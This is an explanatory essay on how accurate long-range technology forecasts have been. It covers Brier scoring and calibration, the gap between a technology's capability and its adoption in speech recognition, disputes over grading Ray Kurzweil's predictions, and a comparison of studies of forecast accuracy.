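# How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been, and how soon imperfect machines are adopted

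## Forecasts, calibration and imperfect systems: the basic terms

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines will be able to do and how widely people will use them. Much of it comes from futurists, people who publish predictions about future technology and society. A long-range forecast looks ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019) used that cut-off in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, when he looked for evidence of how accurate such forecasts are for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He found less than he had hoped. Most of the arguments he met were anecdotes, in which believers in forecasting cited a few old predictions that look prescient and sceptics a few that failed badly.

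A single prediction shows what there is to measure. On 1 October 1997 Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, said he believed that within ten years speech recognition (software that turns spoken words into text or commands) would be good enough to become "a standard part of the interface", alongside the keyboard and mouse. *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* (Schreiber, 2006) is the source for the quotation and its date.

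Whether Gates's prediction came true depends on what "standard part" means. In January 2008, three months after the time ran out, he told a trade show in Las Vegas that the "first digital decade" had been "largely driven by keyboard and mouse", according to Speech Technology's *Speech in the Next 'Digital Decade'*, which suggests a miss. But if "standard part" means "comes with the computer", the prediction could be scored as a hit. Microsoft had put speech recognition into its Office XP software years earlier, and an employee, in Microsoft's *billg demo day*, recalled showing Gates the version in Windows Vista. In September 1997, the journalist Jim Forbes reported a stronger claim in *Speak Now, or Hold Your PC*, that Gates expected speech soon to be the primary means of controlling a PC. That claim is much harder to score as a hit.

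Gates expressed his confidence only with the words "I believe", which could mean a probability of 55% or 95%. By his own account of the decade, people didn't talk to their computers much once the software existed. A forecaster's confidence and people's use of a technology once it exists need separate measures.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of a set of predictions that a judge marks as having come true. Meteorologists use the term differently. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists who maintain a guide to grading forecasts, gives an invented example of a year in which rain followed 82 of 120 forecasts of rain, a hit rate of 68% in the ordinary sense. It rained on 105 days in all, so the forecaster predicted 78% of the rainy days, and meteorologists call this second figure the hit rate. Nobody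 can calculate it for a futurist, because there is no list of everything that happened that he might have foreseen. A futurist's hit rate in the ordinary sense therefore doesn't reflect how many inventions he failed to predict.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be tested more strictly. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

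The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who was certain and wrong every time scores 1. Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau and presented it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2. The version now generally used for yes-or-no events halves his numbers.

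Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of ten events, and five of them happen. Each event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each one that did not scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The ten scores add up to 3.40, so the average is 0.34. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25 on each event whether or not it happened, which gives a better (lower) average.

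A little algebra shows where the extra 0.09 comes from. If a forecaster gives the same probability *f* to a batch of events, and a share *p* of them happens, the Brier score for the batch is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for bad calibration, here (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The rest, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, remains even when the forecaster gives exactly the right frequency. The sum is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by bluffing. Brier wanted this property, and wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

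The person who said 50% every time was perfectly calibrated, because five of the ten events happened, but the forecasts were useless. Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who says, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will come up heads. A better forecaster might have given 80% to five of the ten events and 20% to the other five. If four of the likely events and one of the unlikely ones happened, calibration would again be perfect, but the score would improve from 0.25 to 0.16. The improvement comes from separating likely events from unlikely ones, which meteorologists call resolution and which calibration alone does not measure. Brier wrote that a close match between stated and observed frequencies in his rain forecasts did not establish how useful the forecasts were, and that the most useful were generally those near 0 or 100%.

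### Easy predictions and hard ones

Hit rates have a similar but worse weakness, because forecasters choose what to predict. As the meteorologists' guide points out, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right, but nobody needs it. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded a number of well-known predictors and gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu attributed this to Caplan's very conservative predictions and his habit of betting against other people's bad ones. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%, yet Luu judged his general picture of the future quite accurate. Caplan's method is a sound way to win bets, but Yegge's list is probably more useful for getting an idea of what is coming. Forecasters can also avoid being wrong by writing that something "may" happen. Luu excluded such statements by the physicist Michio Kaku, since they are true whether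 or not the thing happens.

A low hit rate can be respectable if the predictions were difficult. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky had the consultancy Arb Research grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The graders marked each prediction for both truth and difficulty, with difficulty running from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Asimov got about half right, which impressed Karnofsky because the predictions were detailed and far from obvious. Heinlein did worse, and some of his correct predictions were easy ones, such as "no time travel".

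Taking difficulty into account seems right, but how hard a prediction was is a matter of opinion. One of Clarke's predictions dropped from "hard" to the middle of the scale when the graders reassessed it, and Karnofsky disagreed with them. He also concedes there is no clear benchmark for a good record.

A forecaster can be judged more reliably against a simple baseline, which is a mechanical forecast that takes no insight, such as "nothing will change" or "the present trend will continue". In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.10, so they contained real information. In 1997 the no-change baseline for computers was that people would still be typing and clicking in 2007. That baseline would have beaten the stronger of the two claims Gates made that autumn.

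Baselines can be surprisingly accurate. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The extended line correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, in 1997. This forecast covered two years, and few technologies have a measure as clear as a chess rating. Most of the long-range forecasts that Muehlhauser examined could not be compared with a baseline of this kind.

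### Forecasts without probabilities

Measuring calibration or computing a Brier score requires numerical probabilities, which futurists have seldom given. Karnofsky notes that his three writers gave none. In the long-range exercises that Muehlhauser studied, forecasters often did not state their confidence, and those who did used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different readers interpret very differently. Some researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from the wording, but Muehlhauser wanted that method validated more extensively before relying on it.

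Calibration in the strict sense therefore can't be measured for most of the historical record. Hit rates are the only substitute, and a crude one. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they meant 50%, but badly calibrated if they meant 90%.

Reading every "will" as 100% is surely too harsh a way to score futurists, since few people who write "will" about a date fifty years off mean that they are certain. But their readers have no way of knowing how much to discount. On the 100% reading, the Brier score equals the share of misses, so a futurist would need to get more than 75% right to beat a person who answers 50% to everything. Asimov, who got a respectable half right, would score much worse than that person.

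### What a machine can do and whether people use it

Gates's prediction also doesn't distinguish between capability, deployment and adoption, which can happen years apart. Capability is what a machine can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment means offering the machine for real use outside tests. Adoption is either the share of possible users who use it or the share of the work done with it. It is important to specify which share is meant, because the two can differ widely. If everyone in an office dictates one memo a year and types the rest, adoption is 100% when measured by users but close to zero when measured by memos.

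Speech recognition illustrates the difference between capability, deployment and adoption. In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, Gates wrote that computers already handled small sets of fixed commands and that within ten years they would be able to decipher an arbitrary sentence (the passage is in Elon University's database of old predictions). This forecast of capability was fairly accurate, at least if transcribing a sentence counts as deciphering it. Deployment came quickly, and by 1999 the public could buy several competing programs that took dictation of ordinary prose. Adoption was slower, and almost nine years later Gates was still describing a world of keyboards and mice.

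The reason was the time it took to correct errors, not the speed of dictation. In *Speech Error Correction*, Larson and Mowatt (2003) asked twelve people who had never used dictation software to read out passages of about ninety words from an old western novel, using one of three commercial programs. They dictated at 102 words a minute, but correcting the text took 544 seconds on average, which reduced the overall rate to 10 words a minute. Even the quickest of the four correction methods, clicking letters on an on-screen keyboard, took 314 seconds.

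The test put the software at a disadvantage, because Larson and Mowatt chose a poorer microphone to produce more errors and did not let people correct them with an ordinary keyboard. An earlier study by Karat and colleagues, which they cite, gives a fairer comparison. People typing produced 32.5 correct words a minute, while new users of dictation managed 13.6 and those who kept using it for some weeks reached 25.1. Larson and Mowatt, who both worked for Microsoft, concluded that people had "little incentive" to switch.

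Dictation software of this period was an imperfect system, meaning a machine that does a task less well than a competent person. It could still be worth using where typing was difficult, even if it made just as many mistakes there. Larson and Mowatt thought that speech could be compelling on pocket devices and tablets, which had no full-size keyboard. Gates told students at Harvard in 2004 that speech recognition was "still imperfect" but might have a big impact in China, where the large number of characters makes a keyboard cumbersome (Harvard Gazette, 2004).

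The uptake of imperfect systems belongs in a study of forecasting because many predictions about machines are predictions about use. Muehlhauser's examples from 1964 include reliable weather forecasts that "will be in use" between 1972 and 1988, and a central data store "with wide access". Gulf News' *Microsoft will focus on voice and touch screens* reported that Gates said in 2008 that Microsoft expected people to do more internet searches by speaking than by typing within five years. That is a forecast of adoption, with a threshold and a date, and better laboratory results alone could not make it true. In Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*, Ri Pierce-Grove, an analyst at the research firm Datamonitor, doubted Gates's vision because she thought the keyboard and mouse had too many advantages for people to abandon them entirely, not because of concerns about accuracy.

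In an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, Gates said that error rates had been falling for a decade but had not reached the "magic threshold" at which speech beats the keyboard, and that it was hard to pick a date when they would. To predict the date, he needed to know both how fast error rates would fall and how many errors people would tolerate when they could type instead.

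## How an old prediction is graded: the case of Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor known for reading machines for the blind and speech recognition software. He is also one of the few futurists who attach dates to long lists of predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, mostly on the assumption that computing will keep improving exponentially. People who have checked the predictions whose dates have passed, including Kurzweil himself, have put his accuracy anywhere from 7% to 94%.

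The best-known figure for the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions is his own, 86%. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The 86% includes the correct and "essentially correct" predictions. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions and put his accuracy at 94%, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie.

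In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers marked on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good works, also marked them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. The 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements, of which 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false". Luu's 2022 grade of 7% is based on 4 correct predictions out of 59.

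| Grader | Statements | Year predicted | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 (from IEEE Spectrum) | 108 | 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 | 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 | 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

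### Which statements count

Kurzweil's complaint that critics pick out his failures is fair. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. A grader needs the whole list or a random sample. Armstrong began with ten predictions drawn at random, judged five more or less true and four more or less false, and then sent the full list to volunteers. Luu used the bulleted list in Wikipedia because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of Kurzweil's 86% figure. That list runs from a voice-operated typewriter predicted for 1985 to predictions about the world in 2019, so Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% cover different sets of predictions.

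Even the length of a complete list depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Counts for one book's account of 2009 include 108, 147 and 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by then, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, then wondered why they had been counted as separate predictions. Counting them separately gives the passage a score of 50%, although its only correct claim was that local roads would remain mostly conventional.

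Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower the forecaster's score. In the 2020 exercise, the assessors agreed perfectly on only five statements. They rated all of them false, and each was about virtual reality so convincing that people would meet, touch and have sex through it. Kurzweil overestimated how fast virtual reality would improve, and the grading counted that one mistake five times.

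Luu did the opposite, marking a prediction with several claims wrong if any one of them was wrong. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the part about books but gave the prediction no credit. Kurzweil graded his own fuller version of it "essentially correct".

### Strict and lenient readings

Three of Kurzweil's predictions about 2009 can be used to compare a strict grading rule with a lenient one. A strict rule might count a prediction as correct only if, by the end of 2009, every part of it was true of most of the people or things it covers. A lenient rule might require only that some examples existed and that the trend was in the predicted direction.

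Kurzweil wrote, "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition," and added that keyboards would still be in use. The prediction is false under the strict rule, because people typed most of their text, but it passes under the lenient rule, because dictation software existed and was spreading. Kurzweil conceded that dictated text was not the majority but marked himself "partially correct", pointing to a dictation app that had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. That grade is generous, because little of the prediction remains without the word "majority".

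Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies," linked by a local network. He later marked this "essentially correct". To support that grade, he imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a computer and a printer, noted that many devices contain more than one processor, and arrived at "close to a dozen". A reader of Armstrong's results replied that a chip with several cores is not several computers. IEEE Spectrum also asked how many of these devices, beyond a phone and its earpiece, were in any sense networked together. Judged strictly, the prediction is false, and even a lenient grader would have to stretch the count to call it true.

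The hardest prediction to grade is "Cables are disappearing", followed by the claim that mice, microphones, displays and printers communicate by short-range wireless. Kurzweil marked it correct because he hadn't written that cables would be gone. Luu marked it wrong and said that cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022. Taken literally, "are disappearing" describes a trend. Mice and printers were losing their cables, but most displays still had them, so half a point seems about right.

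So the lenient rule passes all three sentences and the strict rule none, while Kurzweil's 86% includes two of them.

The no-change baseline is a good limit on how leniently to read a prediction. A reading that was already true when the forecaster wrote can't earn credit as a forecast. Kurzweil predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would be in use, and defended this by saying that he had not claimed they would be common. But Luu points out that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. Rennie makes the same objection to Kurzweil's statement, in a 2005 talk, that "by 2010 computers will disappear". If Kurzweil meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, much of his audience probably already had such devices in their pockets.

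### How late is too late

Kurzweil expected the 12 "essentially correct" predictions to come true within a year or two. He argues that he had specified decades, not years, and that his critics had expected these things to take far longer or never happen. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and in 2010 IBM was building one that would start operating in 2012. Kurzweil called the prediction "off by a few years", while a critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong".

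An error of three years on a forecast made about ten years ahead is surely not laughable. But Kurzweil says he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, because most inventions fail through bad timing. An error of three years matters a great deal for that purpose. IEEE Spectrum notes that anyone who launched products in the 1990s that depended on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

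Some predictions that were false in 2019 have since come true or come much closer. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to take place at a distance. That happened in 2020, but because of the pandemic, which Armstrong had told his assessors to ignore. Kurzweil also expected "virtual artists" in every field of the arts. Luu thought reality was not even close to this in 2019, but programs that produce pictures, songs and prose on request have since become ordinary consumer products. Kurzweil also predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be widely used. That forecast now looks very good for neural networks, but no better than before for genetic algorithms.

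Other predictions are little closer to coming true. Kurzweil expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in computer chips by 2019. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier results wrote in 2020 that these were "not even on the horizon", and silicon is still standard. Paper books have not become obsolete either. The same commenter thought Kurzweil had been much better on software than on hardware and biology, which fits what has happened since.

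Armstrong considered two ways in which Kurzweil might be right about events but wrong about dates. If Kurzweil was ten years early, most of the 2019 list should be true in 2029. If he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, most of it should be true in 2039. Nobody seems to have regraded the whole list as of 2025 or 2026, but the uneven progress so far doesn't suggest a single delay that a grader could allow for. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because most of these predictions stay true once they become true, so almost any of them will pass if the grader waits long enough.

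The signed error, which is the actual date minus the predicted date, is more informative. It is positive when the forecaster expected something too soon. The error was about three years for the supercomputer, and it is at least seven years and still growing for nanotube chips.

### Who judges

The professional futurist who wrote *more on technological forecasting accuracy* had also given himself a high mark. He had reviewed his own forecasts from the 1990s and found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. The total, 88%, is within two points of Kurzweil's count for himself, which the other futurist considered essentially sound.

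Independent judges have their own weaknesses. Armstrong's nine volunteers and the Youtopia group marked the same 172 statements, but their results differed by 12 points. Luu also distrusts the 2020 assessors because many came from one online forum, LessWrong. A reader of the 2013 results suggested that volunteers might not know about the newest products, while Kurzweil might overestimate how widespread they were. The reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments to see how many marks they changed, which would have been a good test.

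At least one dispute was about what a prediction meant, with little disagreement over the facts. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be "commonly used" in 2009, and he defended this with a list of manufacturers. But he also cited a forecast that one important type would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of "commonly used" in 2009.

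The 2020 data show which statements divided the judges most. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation of the marks is 0 if everyone agrees, about 1.4 if the marks are spread evenly, and 2 if half the judges choose 1 and half choose 5. The average across the 105 statements was 0.97. The highest, 1.7, was for the claim that computing would be everywhere, so that a student without a computer would be "rarely an issue". A figure above 1.4 means that the marks clustered at the two ends, so some judges were sure the claim was true and others were sure it was false. Kurzweil hadn't named a country, and the answer presumably depends on which students a judge has in mind. The next highest, 1.6, was for the claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks, which looks plainly false unless "fully" is read as "mostly".

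The assessors did not unanimously rate any statement true. The one that came closest, with an average mark of 1.3, was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue". Armstrong argued that this was less obvious in 1999 than it looks now, but he had instructed assessors to ignore difficulty, so even "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true.

### Partial credit and the total

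The same 3,078 judgements can produce quite different scores. Counting only "true" gives 12%. Adding "weakly true" gives 24%, and excluding "cannot decide" from the total raises this to 27%. A sliding scale, with three-quarters of a point for "weakly true", half for "cannot decide" and a quarter for "weakly false", gives about 30%.

Luu prefers to average the marks for each statement and then round to the nearest grade. Only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) then count as true. He calls the pooled percentages meaningless, partly because assessors could skip statements. This objection is weaker than it sounds for the 2020 exercise, because assessors filled in 86% of the possible marks, and leaving out the four people with gaps in their answers made no noticeable difference. Averaging also pushes grades towards the middle. If half the assessors say "true" and half say "false", the average is "cannot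 decide", which none of them chose. Luu's method lowers the share of false statements too, from 50% to about 30%.

Most of the gap between 86% and 7% comes from how people read the sentences. Counting "weakly true" as correct, the two groups of volunteers gave Kurzweil 42% and 30% for his 2009 predictions, which accounts for 44 to 56 of the 79 points. The rest comes from Luu's refusal to give partial credit, how he treated bundled claims, and his inclusion of the predictions for 2019, which Armstrong's assessors also graded lower. The volunteers' figures are the best available because they cover complete lists and come from several people who had no reputation at stake. They suggest that roughly a third of the predictions for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019 came true.

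### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why he had learned so little from old long-range forecasts. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and others couldn't be checked because the necessary facts were missing. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities and had little incentive to be accurate, and there was usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with. Hardly any studies could show which methods had made forecasts better or worse. It was also unclear whether the old exercises resembled Open Philanthropy's own forecasting.

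Kurzweil's record illustrates most of these problems, including the vagueness already described. Missing facts are a smaller problem. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, which was hard to check because one of the two sources counted only people 15 and over. It would be far harder to find out what share of the world's text people dictate. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities with his predictions, so nobody can measure his calibration.

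The lack of a baseline undermines even the more favorable verdicts. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator" because he considered a 30% hit rate much better than chance for such specific predictions. When a reader asked how to calculate chance, the answer was "Subjective impression". Another reader remembered marking agreement or disagreement in the book's margins while in high school. Those notes could have provided a rough baseline, but the copy didn't turn up.

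Kurzweil presumably has a financial incentive to make exciting predictions, because he earns large speaking fees. But he did go back and check his predictions, whereas Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent forecasting studies had checked theirs. Luu blames Kurzweil's failures on his faith in exponential growth. Luu may be right, but one person's record can't show whether the method or the forecaster was at fault. Kurzweil's case adds little to the question of relevance to Open Philanthropy, which is specific to that organization's work.

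### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One of Kurzweil's predictions avoids several of these problems. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed that the $20,000 stake would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (*Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil 2002).

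Turing left most of the details open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*. Each man, or his representative, sits on a committee with a third member they choose together. The committee appoints three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the computer and each of the three people by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours.

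To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A session includes at least three such trials. The general rules don't specify how many of the trials the computer has to pass, though the committee can settle such details.

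The rules had some use in 2014, when contest organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and posted a transcript of a conversation with it. The Daily Dot quotes him objecting that the interviews reportedly lasted only five minutes each, which made naive judges easy to fool.

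The bet also has no "essentially correct" grade. In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil describes a film he was making in which a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own vision of the future would have been right.

The bet runs until the end of 2029. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 524 forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (open since May 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. A smaller group on the same site gave a median estimate of April 2029 for when an AI will pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The forecasters probably think Kapor's version is easier, or the two groups disagree. Otherwise, the probability of a pass would have to rise from 50% to 85% in under nine months.

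## The record of technology predictions made decades ahead

Kurzweil is a single, unusually bold forecaster. Researchers have also graded several broader collections of long-range technology forecasts, and they marked between 14% and 76% of the forecasts as correct, depending on the collection.

The oldest of these studies, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), also covers the longest period. It compares predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true.

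In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) graded the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts marked each innovation on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" and "Okay" down to "Oops" and "What?". About 45% of the innovations averaged "Okay" or better, which counted as a hit. The experts gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

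Military forecasts have the highest score. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Both men worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the ten experts who scored the statements were senior civilian Army scientists. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and averaged 0.76.

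Kott and Perconti compare their result with two others. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. *A case study of long-term Delphi accuracy* (Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011) found that 13 of the 18 predictions were right after thirty years. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found much lower success rates, about 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer-range ones.

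Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later did similar work for Open Philanthropy. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) uses 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects including technology, population and the economy. Her team managed to check 435 of them.

Karnofsky commissioned the last study, which covers three science-fiction writers. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". His consultancy, Arb Research, searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction. The tables in *The track record of futurists seems fine* cover 458 predictions made thirty years or more ahead, though most had no clear date, so Arb filled in a typical horizon for the author.

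| Study | Predictions graded | Horizon | Rule for a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions of 1890–1940 | Various | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average mark of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 | 30 years | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | The long-range part of a set of about 300 | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon around the stated year | 14% |
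| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | 10 years or more | Same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% (technology 37%) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Leech | 458 | 30 years or more | "Unambiguously right"; unclear cases left out | 44% (Heinlein 32%, Asimov 44%, Clarke 47%) |

### Why the results differ so much

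Part of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye's team and Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti asked only whether, by 2020, at least one system in any technologically developed country had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment.

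Suppose someone had predicted in 1996 that armies would have robot scouts in 2020. If one army had tried out a robot scout in 2005, the forecast would be true under Kott and Perconti's rule but a failure under the 30% rule, because the window for a 24-year forecast runs from about 2013 to 2027. If the first robot scout had appeared in 2025, the forecast would pass the 30% rule and fail Kott and Perconti's. The 30% rule is therefore stricter only about forecasts that were too cautious, which Kott and Perconti's rule never counts as failures.

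Robot scouts are on the list of 81, and seven of the nine marks that Kott and Perconti published for them are a full 1. Kott and Perconti graded only the technology because whether armies buy such machines in quantity depends on wars and budgets. That seems reasonable for people who plan research. But the score of 0.76 therefore measures how well the forecasts predicted capability and the first steps of deployment, and it provides very little information about adoption.

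They also report that 89% of the statements pointed to research that had made progress and was still active. That measure is generous, since a predicted weapon that is never built can count as a success as long as research on it continues.

Mullins used the same 30% rule as Fye's team but found that 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, compared with their 14%, so the rules can't explain the whole difference. Most of it must come from the forecasts themselves. Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's reports partly for their analytical rigour. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye's team excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their 14% describes forecasts made 11 to 20 years ahead.

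The two studies' findings also differ on whether accuracy depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and its horizon affected accuracy. In Mullins's sample the horizon made little difference: the success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The scoring rule probably helped the longest forecasts, since it allowed an error of three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one.

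Accuracy varied widely from report to report. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were right (68%), compared with 11 of 61 (18%) in a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

 

Some of the RAND survey's predictions were odd. One was that soldiers would carry a light rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942, and Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading it. Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion, and in her totals, quantitative trends were 48% accurate and experts 16%. The method may matter less than it appears to, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, and accuracy ranged from 20% to 68% across the three reports that used quantitative trends.

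Two of the studies graded forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, so comparing their results gives a rough check on the grading. Albright's experts judged about 45% of the book's hundred innovations correct, and Mullins's team did the same for 12 of the 32 forecasts it checked from the book (38%). The two results are about as close as one could expect with so few forecasts.

The 72% accuracy for mental health care is based on only 18 predictions, 13 of them correct. Tossing a coin for each prediction would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty. If all five mistakes were developments that the forecasters expected but that never happened, answering "no" to all 18 would have scored 14, one more than the forecasters.

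### Computers against everything else

Two of the studies found that forecasters did much better on information technology than on physical technology. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in each of the other eight fields, which include defence, aerospace, materials and health. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for 38 statements about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for 43 statements about weapons, protection and vehicles.

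The military gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If a mark of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, the information group had 36 hits out of 38 and the physical group had 30 out of 43. If the two groups were equally predictable, a difference that large would occur about four times in a thousand. If only marks above 0.5 count, the hits fall to 32 and 27, and the probability rises to 35 in a thousand, which is still fairly strong evidence.

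Weapons fired at targets in plain sight were the weakest category, at 0.50. Some of the misses in this category were unavoidable because the forecasters contradicted each other. One source predicted that a gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun, and another predicted that no ground or air vehicle would.

Albright attributes the gap to steady trends. By 1967, computers and communications equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years, so forecasters could extrapolate. Falling costs also let more people experiment with the technology, which sustained the improvement. He recommends looking for other technologies with similar trends.

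It is hard to know in advance which trends will last. In *Future Shock* (1970), the futurist Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 in 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. That trend was as easy to see as the one in computing, but airline passengers today fly no faster than they did in 1970. Albright, writing in 2002, could pick out the right trend with the benefit of hindsight.

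A forecaster can also get the trend right and its consequences wrong. In 1998 Patrick Dixon, a British futurist, foresaw that phone lines would keep getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005. Kurzweil relied heavily on the improvement of computers, but most of his predictions for 2019 failed.

Neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti adjusted for how difficult each prediction was. "Pervasive business use of computers" was surely a safer prediction in 1967 than human hibernation, so part of the gap between fields may come from what people chose to predict about each one. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious".

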